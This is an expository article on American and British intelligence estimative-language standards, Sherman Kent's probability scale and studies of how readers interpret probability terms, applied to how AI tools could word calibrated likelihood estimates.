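# Intelligence Estimative-Language Standards as a Model for AI Confidence Reporting

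## What problem were estimative-language standards meant to solve?

Intelligence analysts often have to write about things they cannot know for certain, such as whether a government intends to attack its neighbour. An estimative-language standard is an official rule for wording such judgements. It sets the estimative terms writers may use to state how likely something is, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain", and gives each term a band, which is the range of probabilities it stands for. The United States and the United Kingdom both have such a standard for their intelligence services. AI systems that help analysts or answer questions directly face the same difficulty of telling readers how sure to be, and one proposal is that they follow the same kind of standard.

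The difficulty came to notice in 1951, when Yugoslavia had broken with Moscow and its Soviet-aligned neighbours were arming. On 20 March the American intelligence agencies issued NIE 29-51, a National Intelligence Estimate (a joint judgement of all the agencies) on the chance of an invasion that year. According to its conclusion, reproduced in the CIA's paper *Yugoslavia*, the agencies could not determine whether the Kremlin had decided to attack. The Kremlin might expect a quick success without effective Western intervention, fear that Western support for Yugoslavia would make the operation costly, or be ready to risk general war. The agencies called an attack in 1951 "a serious possibility".

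Sherman Kent, who sat on the Board of National Estimates that presided over the drafting, recounted the aftermath in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after publication, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65-to-35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was taken aback, because he and his staff had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board, and their answers ranged from 20-to-80 to 80-to-20. They had worked on the sentence together and agreed on its wording while disagreeing about the odds it expressed. Kent began to wonder whether the office's twenty-eight earlier estimates had the same problem.

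On 4 May the agencies published a follow-up, the CIA's *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), which still used the phrase. The review listed new Soviet equipment in Hungary, Bulgaria and Romania and at least five Bulgarian divisions along the Yugoslav border, and said these developments gave "added emphasis" to the serious possibility of an invasion. A reader who took the phrase to mean 20% and one who took it to mean 80% could both accept that statement, but neither could tell from it how much the odds had changed. No invasion came, but that does not show which Board member's estimate was most accurate, since all of them had allowed for both outcomes.

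### Kent's scale and its opponents

Kent and a colleague on the Board, the lawyer Max Foster, started with the word "possible". Anything that is neither certain nor impossible is possible, so the word doesn't indicate how likely something is. They proposed to reserve it for important matters on which the evidence gave no basis for estimating odds, and to forbid any adjective in front of it, as in "serious possibility".

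For everything else they drew up a table. They first listed eleven phrases and assigned odds to each, but abandoned this version because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions and the words could not have conveyed them. Their second version started with the numbers and had five steps. The last column below shows the range calculated from each margin.

| Estimative term | Probability | Margin | Implied range |
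|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 | 2–12% |

The ranges do not quite cover the scale, since no term includes 15%, for instance. Kent's own use was also somewhat inconsistent. He listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", which the table puts at 30%, but his note to readers explained it as about one chance in four. He described the categories as rough. Even so, a table like this would have exposed the disagreement over Yugoslavia before publication, because a Board member thinking of 20% and another thinking of 80% could not both have agreed to the same term.

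Some officials liked the table and pinned it to their walls, while others laughed at it. The reasoned opposition came from colleagues whom Kent called "poets", in contrast to "mathematicians" like himself. One of them told him that he was giving language a bogus precision. The poets wanted to keep expressions such as "may well" and "distinctly possible", which they thought added flavour to a sentence. Kent replied that this flavour came from hinting at odds the writer had no evidence to state. The poets also argued that there are as many poets among readers as among writers, and that such readers will miss a defined meaning however carefully the writer chooses the term. Kent had less of an answer to this argument, and he granted the point while deploring it. Experiments can test this claim about how people read, and the results matter a good deal for whether defined terms can work.

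Kent's standard terms also met more ordinary obstacles. People kept introducing synonyms, including some at the top of the agency. Kent recalled that "we believe" came from General Smith, the director of the CIA, and nobody could tell a director that the words he had just written on a draft were not permitted. If "we believe" and "likely" each stand for 75%, then "we believe it likely" would literally mean about 56%, which no writer intends. Related professions also had their own scales. Photo-interpreters used "possible" roughly where Kent wanted "probable", and "probable" where he wanted "almost certain". Even a correct term could mislead. Kent admitted that an analyst who sees a 30% chance of something grave and writes "unlikely" will sound more dismissive than he means to, and the only remedy he offered was to use more words.

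Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, but the idea kept some following in the military, as *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. In January 1976 it began a trial in which analysts put percentages into the text of selected products, together with a letter (A, B or C) for their confidence in the source material. Some of the analysts warned that a percentage could make a hunch seem more precise than it was. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, but only 128 replied, all of them in defence. A majority favoured the percentages, and there was little enthusiasm for the letters. Despite the low response, the DIA acted on the results, keeping the percentages for major judgements and dropping the letters. The practice seems to have lapsed within a few years, after the officials who had pushed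 for it moved on.

Elsewhere, analysts kept their old habits. *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates* (Kesselman, 2008) examined the key judgements of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s and found that analysts favoured "will" by a wide margin, using it over 700 times even though it states no odds.

### From Iraq to the official standards

The intelligence failure over Iraq revived the matter. Before the invasion of 2003, American and British agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The British *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), usually called the Butler Review after its chairman, Lord Butler, concluded that Iraq had held no significant stocks fit for use, if it had held any. The review also examined the government's dossier of September 2002, which drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC),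 the body that agrees intelligence judgements for British ministers. The dossier omitted warnings about how little intelligence lay behind some of the judgements. For example, the JIC knew that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy would need substantial re-engineering before they could be used in a uranium centrifuge. The dossier left this out, which made a nuclear purpose look more plausible than it had in the JIC's own assessment.

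Readers in 2002 could not tell how little intelligence the judgement rested on, which is a different problem from the one Kent found in 1951, when readers could not tell how likely the analysts thought an attack was. The Butler committee therefore recommended that the JIC state significant limitations in the intelligence alongside its key judgements. It asked the agencies only to review their conventions on wording and did not argue for a particular approach. In its reply of the same title (2005), the UK Government reported that JIC assessments now carried an "Assessment Base" box describing the extent and depth of the intelligence behind them, and that the head of the drafting staff had reissued the guidance on language.

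The American response began with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which requires regular reviews of finished intelligence by someone who had no part in producing it. Under the provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, reviewers should check, among other things, whether a product manages to "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". It prescribes no vocabulary or numbers. In March 2005 a presidential commission on the Iraq failure called for routine practices for quantifying uncertainty. Soon afterwards, as Marchio recounts, National Intelligence Estimates began to carry a box headed "What We Mean When We Say". The box distinguished the likelihood of an event from the level of confidence in the judgement, and it listed the likelihood terms in order without percentages.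 A draft standard for all the agencies failed to gain approval in 2007 and 2008. By 2014 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was revising its directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, to include a likelihood scale adapted from Kent's table. ICD 203 and the British Probability Yardstick now both tie estimative terms to numerical bands.

### Likelihood, confidence and calibration

Likelihood here means the probability that a statement is true or that an event will occur. Analytic confidence is a rating, usually high, moderate or low, of how sound the basis for that judgement is, and it is never a probability. The same likelihood can be given with different levels of confidence. Someone who has examined a fair coin can put heads at 50% with high analytic confidence. An analyst with one doubtful source on a foreign leader's plans might also say 50%, but should rate the confidence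 low. In its March 2002 assessment, which the Butler committee printed, the JIC addressed both in one sentence when it continued to judge that Iraq had an offensive chemical weapons programme, "although there is very little intelligence relating to it". Without that last clause, the judgement would read as much firmer.

Engineers use "confidence" to mean something else. Many AI systems attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to an output, as when an image classifier labels a vehicle a tank with a score of 0.93. People often read the score as the likelihood that the label is correct, which may or may not be justified, and the score does not show whether the system has ever processed similar images. An officer trained on intelligence reports could easily take "confidence: 0.93" to mean that the evidence is good.

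How far to trust such a number depends on its source's calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the statements to which a calibrated source gives 80% should prove true. In symbols, P(true | stated probability p) = p for every p that the source uses. One case can hardly ever settle whether a source is calibrated, as the invasion that never came shows, so a test needs many judgements with known outcomes. The judgements also need numerical meanings. "Serious possibility" can't be scored without one, but Kent's table gives "probable" a numerical band, so a writer whose "probable" statements come true half the time is overconfident by that table. In a 2011 report that Marchio quotes, the National Research Council warned the Director of National Intelligence that analysts could not evaluate the accuracy of their work over time without explicit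 quantifiers. Forecasting skill also requires more than calibration. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but of little help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

There are four ways to get an estimate of uncertainty from a language model, the kind of program behind conversational assistants. The first two are for the model to write a number ("I am 80% sure") or a phrase ("this is likely"), which it generates in the same way as the rest of its answer. The third uses the probabilities that the model computes for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as it produces text one token at a time. For a yes-or-no question, an engineer can compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The fourth is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count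 how often the answers agree. If 14 of 20 answers name the same country, the agreement is 0.7. For longer answers, someone first has to decide which ones mean the same thing. High agreement shows that the model is consistent, but its answers can still be wrong.

The four may not match. A model might call an answer "almost certain" but give it only 12 times when asked the same question 20 times. Researchers use the term "faithful expression" for a match between the uncertainty a model puts into words and the uncertainty in its internal probabilities or repeated answers. This differs from calibration, which compares the stated probability with how often the answers are correct.

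Kent could find out what his colleagues had meant by asking them. The standards that descend from his table assume a writer who has formed a judgement, has some sense of how good the evidence is, and then picks a term from a list. It is much less clear what the term would describe when a language model uses it, although an examiner can ask a model the same question a thousand times and count the answers. This raises the question of whether the fixed vocabulary, the numerical bands and the separate rating of analytic confidence, all written for human analysts, carry over to a machine, or only some of them do.

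## What do the American and British standards prescribe?

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the American intelligence agencies and sets rules for all of them in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The British rules come from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets common standards for government analysts. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) contains the current Probability Yardstick, published in March of that year. Both standards use a seven-band probability scale, and the American scale offers two sets of terms for its bands. In the British column, "≈" means "approximately".

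| ICD 203 band | ICD 203, first set | ICD 203, second set | UK band | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote | >0% to ≈5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable | ≈10% to ≈20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable | ≈25% to ≈35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds | ≈40% to <50% | realistic possibility |
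| 55–80% | likely | probable | ≈55% to ≈75% | likely or probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable | ≈80% to ≈90% | highly likely |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain | ≈95% to <100% | almost certain |

The table pairs the terms by their order on each scale, so two terms in the same row may cover different probabilities. "Roughly even chance" and "realistic possibility" overlap only between 45% and 50%. Both countries use "unlikely", but the British band is less than half as wide as the American one and lies inside it. The American scale is symmetrical around an even chance, while the British scale has four terms for events less likely than not and three for events more likely than not.

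In the disagreement over Yugoslavia, Kent's 65% would have been "likely" on both scales. His colleagues at 20% and 80% would have written "highly unlikely" and "highly likely" on the British scale. Under ICD 203, each of them could have chosen between two terms, because 20% is the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely", and 80% is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely".

The probability table in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* is the same as when the Director, James Clapper, signed the directive in January 2015. The published amendments since then concern other matters. One, made after August 2022, strengthened the independence of the ombuds, the official who handles analysts' complaints about bias and political pressure. Another requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive training in the standards every year.

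Congress has since addressed training again, in a law of December 2025 that includes a section on annual training and a report regarding analytic standards (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2025). An earlier bill had a section with the same heading that added instruction on avoiding political bias, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). In April 2026 ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203, under a notice that ODNI was reviewing the agencies' policies for compliance with "Executive direction". The bands could therefore change, and anyone who writes them into software should record which version they used.

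### Gaps, shared boundaries and certainty

The British Yardstick has gaps between its bands, so no term covers 7%, 22%, 37%, 52%, 78% or 93%. Defence Intelligence (2023) explained that the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". The organisation, which supplies intelligence to the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces, had developed the first version of the Yardstick in the early 2000s. It was writing for members of the public who had seen phrases like "realistic possibility" in its Twitter updates on the war in Ukraine.

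The gaps between the British bands cause little trouble for a person who thinks in steps of five percentage points, because every multiple of five from 5% to 95% except 50% falls in exactly one band. An analyst who feels that something is "about 75 or 80%" can choose either figure and use the matching term, and hardly anyone would insist on 78%. Software does not routinely work in steps of five, and on a strict reading of the bounds, 25 of the 99 whole percentages from 1% to 99% have no term.

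The gap at 50% is harder to explain, and PHIA gives no reason for it. "Realistic possibility" stops just below 50% and "likely" starts at about 55%, so British analysts have no term for an even chance. One effect is that they have to lean to one side or the other. This may be intentional, since analysts who would rather not commit could otherwise answer "about even."

The American bands, by contrast, run from 1% to 99% without gaps. ODNI doesn't explain this choice either, but the directive describes degrees of likelihood as "a full spectrum", and a continuous scale gives every point in that range a term. But six round numbers of the kind people tend to choose (5%, 20%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%) each belong to two bands, and the directive doesn't specify which term to use for them.

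Neither scale has a term for 0% or 100%. The American terms stop at 1% and 99%, and the British ones stop just short of the two ends. Both scales are for judgements, and PHIA holds that analysts try to resolve the uncertainty in these but cannot fully eliminate it. Plain information needs no estimative term, and ICD 203 requires products to distinguish it clearly from assumptions and judgements. An analyst who has counted twelve trucks in a satellite image can simply report them, but the statement that the unit is about to move is a judgement and needs an estimative term. If an image classifier counted the trucks, however, the number is itself an estimate, and reporting it as plain information hides some of the uncertainty.

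NATO's 2016 doctrine for intelligence procedures uses a coarser five-term scale: "highly unlikely" (below 10%), "unlikely" (10–40%), "even chance" (40–60%), "likely" (60–90%) and "highly likely" (above 90%).

### The rules for using the terms

ICD 203 requires any analytic product that expresses likelihood to use one of its two sets of terms. Neither set includes "serious possibility", "may" or "could". A percentage alone would not satisfy the rule as ODNI worded it, but the directive does not forbid printing one next to the term. The rule applies to the product, whoever drafted it, so it would also cover a sentence that an analyst copies into a report from an AI tool. The directive does not mention AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an outside list, shows a separate directive on AI, ICD 505, from January 2025.

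ODNI strongly encourages analysts not to mix terms from the two sets. A reader who finds "likely" in one paragraph and "probable" in the next could reasonably look for a difference, although both mean 55–80%. A product that mixes the sets must include a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same assessment of probability. The Yardstick avoids the problem by listing "likely or probable" as a single entry.

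Mixing terms from the two countries is an easier mistake. "Highly likely" is the British term for 80–90%, but it appears in neither American set; those use "very likely" and "highly probable". A language model trained on both countries' reports could easily write "highly likely" in an American product, which would break the rule even though most readers would understand the term well enough.

The British rules on wording are more permissive. The Common Analytical Standards (PHIA, 2025) ask analysts to use the Yardstick but allow other probabilistic language if analysts state and explain what it means. A British analyst could therefore write "a serious possibility, by which we mean about 65%". ICD 203 has no comparable exception, though it lets agencies add their own standards for particular missions. The American requirement to use one of the sets is also a "must", while the British one is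 a "should".

PHIA says the Yardstick uses terms because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% could make them look more precise than they are. Kent's poets raised the same objection to his table, but PHIA treats it as a reason to fix the meaning of the terms. The argument is weaker for a tool whose estimate starts out as a number, and for human judgements it depends on how readers respond to terms and to numbers.

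PHIA also expects the Yardstick to make writers more disciplined. It warns against sentences of the form "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which sound like judgements but don't make clear what the judgement is. Conversational assistants readily produce such sentences. If they had to replace "might" with a term from the list, they would have to choose between, say, "unlikely" and "realistic possibility", and a reader could later check how often statements using each term came true.

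In both countries, analysts are expected to state their analytic confidence as well as likelihood. ICD 203 does not require a rating such as "high confidence", but analysts who use one must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. The rule prevents sentences like "We have low confidence that an attack is likely", which some readers will take to mean that an attack is improbable. The analyst must instead write that an attack is likely, then state the low confidence in that judgement in a separate sentence. The British documents contain no such ban, but they treat likelihood and confidence as separate frameworks. Analysts use set criteria to rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, and include a statement explaining the rating.

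This rule affects AI tools that report, for example, that a vehicle is "very likely a tank (confidence: 0.93)". ODNI probably did not have confidence scores in mind when it wrote the rule, but the report still puts the word "confidence" next to an estimative term. If tests have shown that the score is calibrated, the tool should label it as a likelihood. Otherwise, the tool should leave the score out, and it has no good basis for "very likely" either.

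Both standards call for more than a probability term. Under ICD 203, analysts should note the causes of uncertainty, such as old or scarce information, gaps in knowledge, or the nature of the issue. They should explain how far the judgement depends on assumptions and what would follow if those assumptions were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators, which are developments that would make the judgement more or less certain. PHIA's standard also calls for indicators, and for opportunities to collect intelligence that would reduce the uncertainty.

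Someone applying these rules to Kent's view of Yugoslavia might have written the following (an invented example):

> An attack on Yugoslavia before the end of 1951 is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have no direct evidence of what the Kremlin has decided. We assume that Moscow expects a quick success without effective Western intervention. We would judge an attack less likely if we saw signs that Moscow takes Western support for Yugoslavia seriously.

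This is much more useful than "a serious possibility", because a reader could dispute the assumption or look for the signs. The date also makes the judgement testable, and PHIA requires falsifiable judgements with a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. A lookup table could turn a tool's number into the term in the first sentence, but the other three sentences require information about the sources and reasoning that the number does not contain.

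Under ICD 203, analysts should also explain whether a major judgement is new, unchanged or different from earlier ones. The defined terms show a change only when the estimate moves into another band. An American analyst whose estimate of the probability of an attack doubles from 22% to 44% can write "unlikely" both times, and has to use other words to tell the reader that the danger has grown.

The standards also provide for checks. Each American agency must run a programme that evaluates its products against ICD 203, and ODNI reviews products from across the agencies and prepares findings for Congress. In the UK, PHIA asks analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each product for audit and record any methods they used. ODNI points out that clear wording makes it possible to assess accuracy once the necessary information is available. But ICD 203 does not require anyone to count how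 often "likely" judgements come true, so an agency could follow every rule about wording without ever measuring its calibration.

### Putting an AI tool's number into words

Suppose an AI tool estimates the likelihood that a military unit will leave its base within a week, and tests have shown that its estimates are calibrated. Its developers want it to report them in the official terms. A lookup table is enough to convert many estimates, but the four below need a further decision.

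| Estimate | ICD 203 | UK Yardstick | What the developers must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | unlikely | realistic possibility | which standard the reader uses |
| 52% | roughly even chance | no term | wording for estimates close to even |
| 78% | likely | no term | which neighbouring band to use |
| 99.7% | no term | almost certain | whether to cap estimates at 99% |

At 42%, the two standards prescribe terms that give quite different impressions. An American commander would read that the unit is unlikely to move, while a British one would read that there is a realistic possibility it will. "Unlikely" can sound dismissive when the event would be grave, a weakness Kent admitted in his own scale. The tool therefore has to be configured for the standard its reader works under.

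The tool also has to keep the numerical probability. Nobody can work out the British term from the American "unlikely" alone, because the American band includes all of the British "unlikely", half of "realistic possibility" and the top edge of "highly unlikely". If the two countries share the tool's reports, each report should include the probability in its data, even if the reader sees only the term.

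None of the Yardstick's terms suits an estimate of 52%. The nearest band is "realistic possibility", but that means less than an even chance, and the tool has put the event slightly above even. "Likely" could suggest too high a probability, since it also covers 75%. The best solution is probably to use PHIA's provision for other wording and have the tool write something like "about an even chance (50–55%)". The developers would have to supply and define this phrase, because the Yardstick has no equivalent.

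The choice matters less at 78%. Rounding to the nearest band gives "highly likely", which starts at about 80%, and a more cautious rule would give "likely", which ends at about 75%. Both limits are approximate and within three points of 78%. The developers should not leave the choice to the tool each time, because the same estimate could then appear as "likely" in one report and "highly likely" in another. A rule that always picks the stronger term will make the tool's reports sound slightly more certain than its numbers justify.

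An estimate of 99.7% lies above the top American band, so a strict lookup would return nothing. The obvious fix is to cap the estimate at 99% and write "almost certain". This is usually reasonable, because few tests can support a number as high as 99.7%. A tool that is right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting all 100 cases right in a 100-case test, so a perfect score would not show that a tool's accuracy is above 99%. By a common statistical rule of thumb, supporting an error rate of 0.3% or less takes about 1,000 cases without an error.

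Developers sometimes do have that much evidence, and then the term hides a difference that may matter. "Almost certain" covers both 95% and 99.7% on the British scale. If a tool labels 10,000 images a day, 95% accuracy means about 500 wrong labels and 99.7% means about 30. The standards are meant for someone writing a limited number of judgements for a reader who considers each one, and the top band is narrow enough for that purpose. A tool that produces thousands of results should also give its error rate.

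Adjacent American bands share a boundary, so an estimate of exactly 80% could be "likely" or "very likely". A tool that rounds to whole percentages before choosing a term will reach that boundary more often than one that uses the unrounded estimate. The simplest rule is to apply the bands to the unrounded estimate and assign each boundary to one side, for instance by counting 80% as "very likely". Any such rule is arbitrary, but readers who can look it up will know how the tool chooses a term.

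The boundaries between terms cause more problems when estimates are updated often. Under ICD 203, recurrent products, such as daily crisis reports, should note any changes in their judgements. A tool that recalculates every hour may move from 79% to 81% and back several times in a day, and the American term would change each time although the probability had barely moved. The estimate could also climb from 57% to 79% in that time and remain "likely" throughout. Developers could have the tool report a change whenever the probability moves by more than a set amount, say ten percentage points, whether or not the term has changed.

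## Do readers take the terms as the standards define them?

An AI tool can follow every rule and print "unlikely" for an estimate of 42%, and its reader may still take the word to mean 15%. Kent conceded to his opponents that many readers would miss a term's defined meaning however carefully the writer chose it. Psychologists have since measured how often this happens. They usually show people an estimative term, alone or in a sentence, and ask what probability it stands for. Often they also ask for the lowest and highest probabilities it could stand for. They then count how many answers fall inside the official band.

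### Analysts' own usage

Analysts write the terms and also read them in one another's reports. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, asked 26 analysts at a British intelligence organisation to put probabilities into words, the reverse of the usual task. Each analyst saw eleven circles divided into black and grey, ranging from 0% to 100% black in steps of 10%. For each circle, they described in words the chance that a spinning pointer would stop on black.

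The 26 analysts produced 145 different phrases, not counting close variants. They used "possible" for probabilities from 10% to 60%. Nobody wrote "realistic possibility", although the British scale of the time gave that term a quarter of the range (25–50%), and nobody wrote "roughly even chance", the American term for the middle. Dhami describes a study of 119 CIA analysts that used a finer version of the task, with 101 circles, and collected 170 different phrases. Individual analysts used their own phrases fairly consistently, so most of the disagreement was between people, as it had been among Kent's colleagues on the Board. Neither group was told to follow a standard, so the results show the habits that analysts bring to an official scale but little about how well they follow one.

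Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, tested the official terms directly. They asked 34 Canadian analysts to rate how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100%, could substitute for each term. Twenty-seven British analysts did a similar task. The probability an analyst rated highest best represents the term for that person. The table gives the averages of these probabilities, next to the American bands and the values for which Dhami's analysts used the same words.

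| Term | ICD 203 band | Canadian average | British average | Dhami's analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| remote (chance) | 1–5% | 23% | 17% | 10% |
| very unlikely | 5–20% | 19% | 18% | 10–20% |
| unlikely | 20–45% | 31% | 28% | 10–40% |
| (roughly) even chance | 45–55% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| likely | 55–80% | 69% | 74% | 60–80% |
| very likely | 80–95% | 83% | 83% | 70–90% |
| almost certain(ly) | 95–99% | 84% | 89% | 90% |

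(For "very unlikely", the British average is for "highly unlikely", which the researchers used as a substitute.)

The averages lie inside the American bands for terms from "very unlikely" to "very likely", but well outside them at the two ends of the scale. ICD 203 reserves "almost certain" for 95–99%, but the Canadian analysts read it as hardly stronger than "very likely". If a colleague changed a judgement from "very likely" to "almost certain", the analysts might not notice that the estimate had risen.

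Individual answers also varied widely around the averages. For "remote chance", the Canadian answers averaged 23% with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 31 percentage points, so at least one analyst must have chosen a probability above 60% for a term meant to describe a slim chance. Some analysts may have misread the question, but the spread was also considerable for ordinary terms. For "likely", it was 25 points among the Canadians and 20 among the British. Overall, only 53% of the British analysts' judgements agreed with the American bands, and 56% with the British scale then in use.

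That British scale had six bands and put "unlikely" at 15–20%, well below what analysts in either country meant by it. PHIA's current Yardstick puts "unlikely" at about 25–35%, which includes the averages for both countries. The averages for "likely" and for "highly" or "very likely" also fit the current bands, but those for the terms at the two ends still don't. Some of the British bands are only ten points wide, so many individual analysts' figures would probably fall outside them even where the average fits.

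### The climate panel's terms

Most of the evidence on untrained readers comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, defines "very unlikely" as below 10%, "unlikely" as below 33%, "likely" as above 66% and "very likely" as above 90%. These ranges overlap, so a probability of 95% is both "likely" and "very likely". Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, point out that readers may not realise this and could reasonably assume that "likely" stops at 90%.

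Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked people what the terms meant in sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report. Some participants had no definitions, others could consult the IPCC's table, and the rest saw the numerical range inside the sentence. Their answers differed clearly from the IPCC's definitions and came closest when the range was in the sentence. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the work abroad in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, collecting 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers again took the terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and printing the range again helped, so the problem is not limited to English.

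Readers' interpretations can differ greatly from the standard definitions. In another of Budescu's surveys, which Wintle and colleagues cite for comparison, the average reader put "unlikely" at 44% and "likely" at 54%, only ten points apart. The IPCC's definitions leave a gap of 33 points between the two terms.

A natural response is to change the definitions to match what readers already think. Ho and colleagues tried two ways of doing this, using answers from about 340 Americans in the international study. The peak value method plots everyone's best estimates for each term as a curve and puts the boundary between two neighbouring terms where their curves cross. The membership function method also uses each person's lowest and highest values. It draws a curve for each person showing how well every probability fits the term, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (absolutely), and then averages the curves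 across people. The band for each term consists of the probabilities where its average curve is higher than any other term's.

| Term | IPCC definition | Peak value | Membership function |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | above 90% | 65–100% | 75–100% |
| likely | above 66% | 45–65% | 40–75% |
| unlikely | below 33% | 15–45% | 15–40% |
| very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% | 0–15% |

By the peak value method, "likely" covers 45–65%, entirely outside the IPCC's range for the word. The researchers then checked the new bands against answers from British and Australian readers. The IPCC's ranges contained 27% of the British best estimates and 25% of the Australian ones, although these readers had access to the IPCC's table. For the membership function bands, the figures were 50% and 45%. For the intelligence terms, the same method produced bands that agreed with 79% of the British analysts' judgements,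 compared with 53% for the American scale.

Some of this improvement comes from making the bands wider. The band for "very likely" grew from 10 points to 25, and a wider band will include more answers whatever readers think the term means. A scale with a single term for everything from 0% to 100% would score perfectly but give the reader no information. Even bands made to fit ordinary usage missed about half of the answers on climate. People disagree about what these terms mean, so no choice of bands can suit everyone.

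The approach would also make the ends of the scale less precise. If "almost certain" had to cover whatever most analysts take it to mean, a service would have no term left to distinguish 99% from 90%. That difference is often what matters most for a warning about a rare disaster or for a system that has to be right nearly every time. Ho and colleagues accept that no single scale suits every purpose and recommend developing one for each field.

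### What moves a reader's interpretation

The pull towards 50% is partly arithmetic. A reader can overestimate "almost certain" by only a few points but may underestimate it by 50, so even random mistakes move the average towards the middle. Vague wording probably adds to this, since a reader who can't tell what a term means has some reason to give a cautious answer near 50%.

In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, which used the ICD 203 bands, readers' estimates were too close to 50% for the extreme terms and too far from it for the milder ones. "Likely" averaged 73% in a sentence and 75% on its own, while the middle of its band is 67.5%. "Unlikely" averaged 29% in a sentence and 22% on its own, while the middle of its band is 32.5%. All four averages are inside the ICD 203 bands, but on the British scale 22% falls in the gap between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely".

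Readers' interpretations also depend on what they know about the event, including its base rate, or how often events of that kind happen. Someone told that rain is "likely" may think of a higher probability in Bergen than in a desert. Weather forecasters are trained to associate particular numbers with particular phrases, but according to Wintle and colleagues, their interpretations vary as much as other people's when the context changes.

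Readers may also interpret the same term differently depending on how serious the event is, such as an infection or a death. David Mandel, a Canadian defence researcher, found a related effect in a military setting. Dhami reports that Mandel's combined group of analysts and students gave a term a higher probability when it described an operation failing than when it described one succeeding. A commander could therefore read "unlikely" as a higher probability in a warning about an ambush than in a forecast of a ceasefire, even if the analyst meant the same probability in both.

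Phrases also direct attention either to the possibility that an event will happen ("some chance") or to the possibility that it won't ("doubtful"). This affects what people do as well as what they think. In an experiment described by Wintle and colleagues, one group read that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of being effective, and another read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". Nearly three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading the first description, although a separate group had given the two phrases the same numerical probabilities. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that verbal probabilities convey an implicit recommendation more clearly than they convey the probability itself, and that numbers do the opposite.

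Even a reader who knows that the American "unlikely" covers 20–45% may take it as advice not to prepare. The British "realistic possibility" covers some of the same probabilities but suggests that preparing is worthwhile. Intelligence services want their analysts to inform decisions without recommending them, but an analyst's choice between these two terms can amount to an unintended recommendation.

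Readers also agree less about what negative phrases mean. In the American sentences that Wintle and colleagues used, best estimates for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" had standard deviations of about 21 points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". The researchers suggest that a positive phrase names the outcome the reader should think about, while a negative one leaves it implicit. They also suggest that people pay more attention to events that happen than to events that don't, and so get less practice with unlikely ones.

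Political views may also matter, depending on the subject. Budescu's team found that people's ideology and beliefs about climate change were related to how they read the IPCC's terms. Wintle and colleagues found no relationship between political orientation and best estimates for statements from intelligence reports. Their participants were mostly Australian, and many may not have had strong opinions on subjects such as the situation in Afghanistan.

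### Where to print the definition

ICD 203 and the Yardstick both attach numbers to their terms, but the numbers help only readers who look at them. Wintle and colleagues therefore compared ways of showing ICD 203's ranges. They gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked for the lowest, best and highest probability that the authors had in mind. They randomly assigned each person to one of four formats: the terms alone, the terms with a link to the full table, the terms with a tooltip showing the range, or the terms followed by the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

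| Format | Average overlap with the official band | Best estimates inside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Term only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
| Tooltip | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap is the range shared by the reader's interpretation and the official band, divided by the total range they cover. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the official band is 5–20%, they share 10 points out of 19, or 53%. This measure penalizes narrow ranges. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 85–90% has understood the American standard but scores only 33%. The share of best estimates inside the band is therefore a better guide to how many readers understood, and the bracketed range is just as clearly ahead on that measure.

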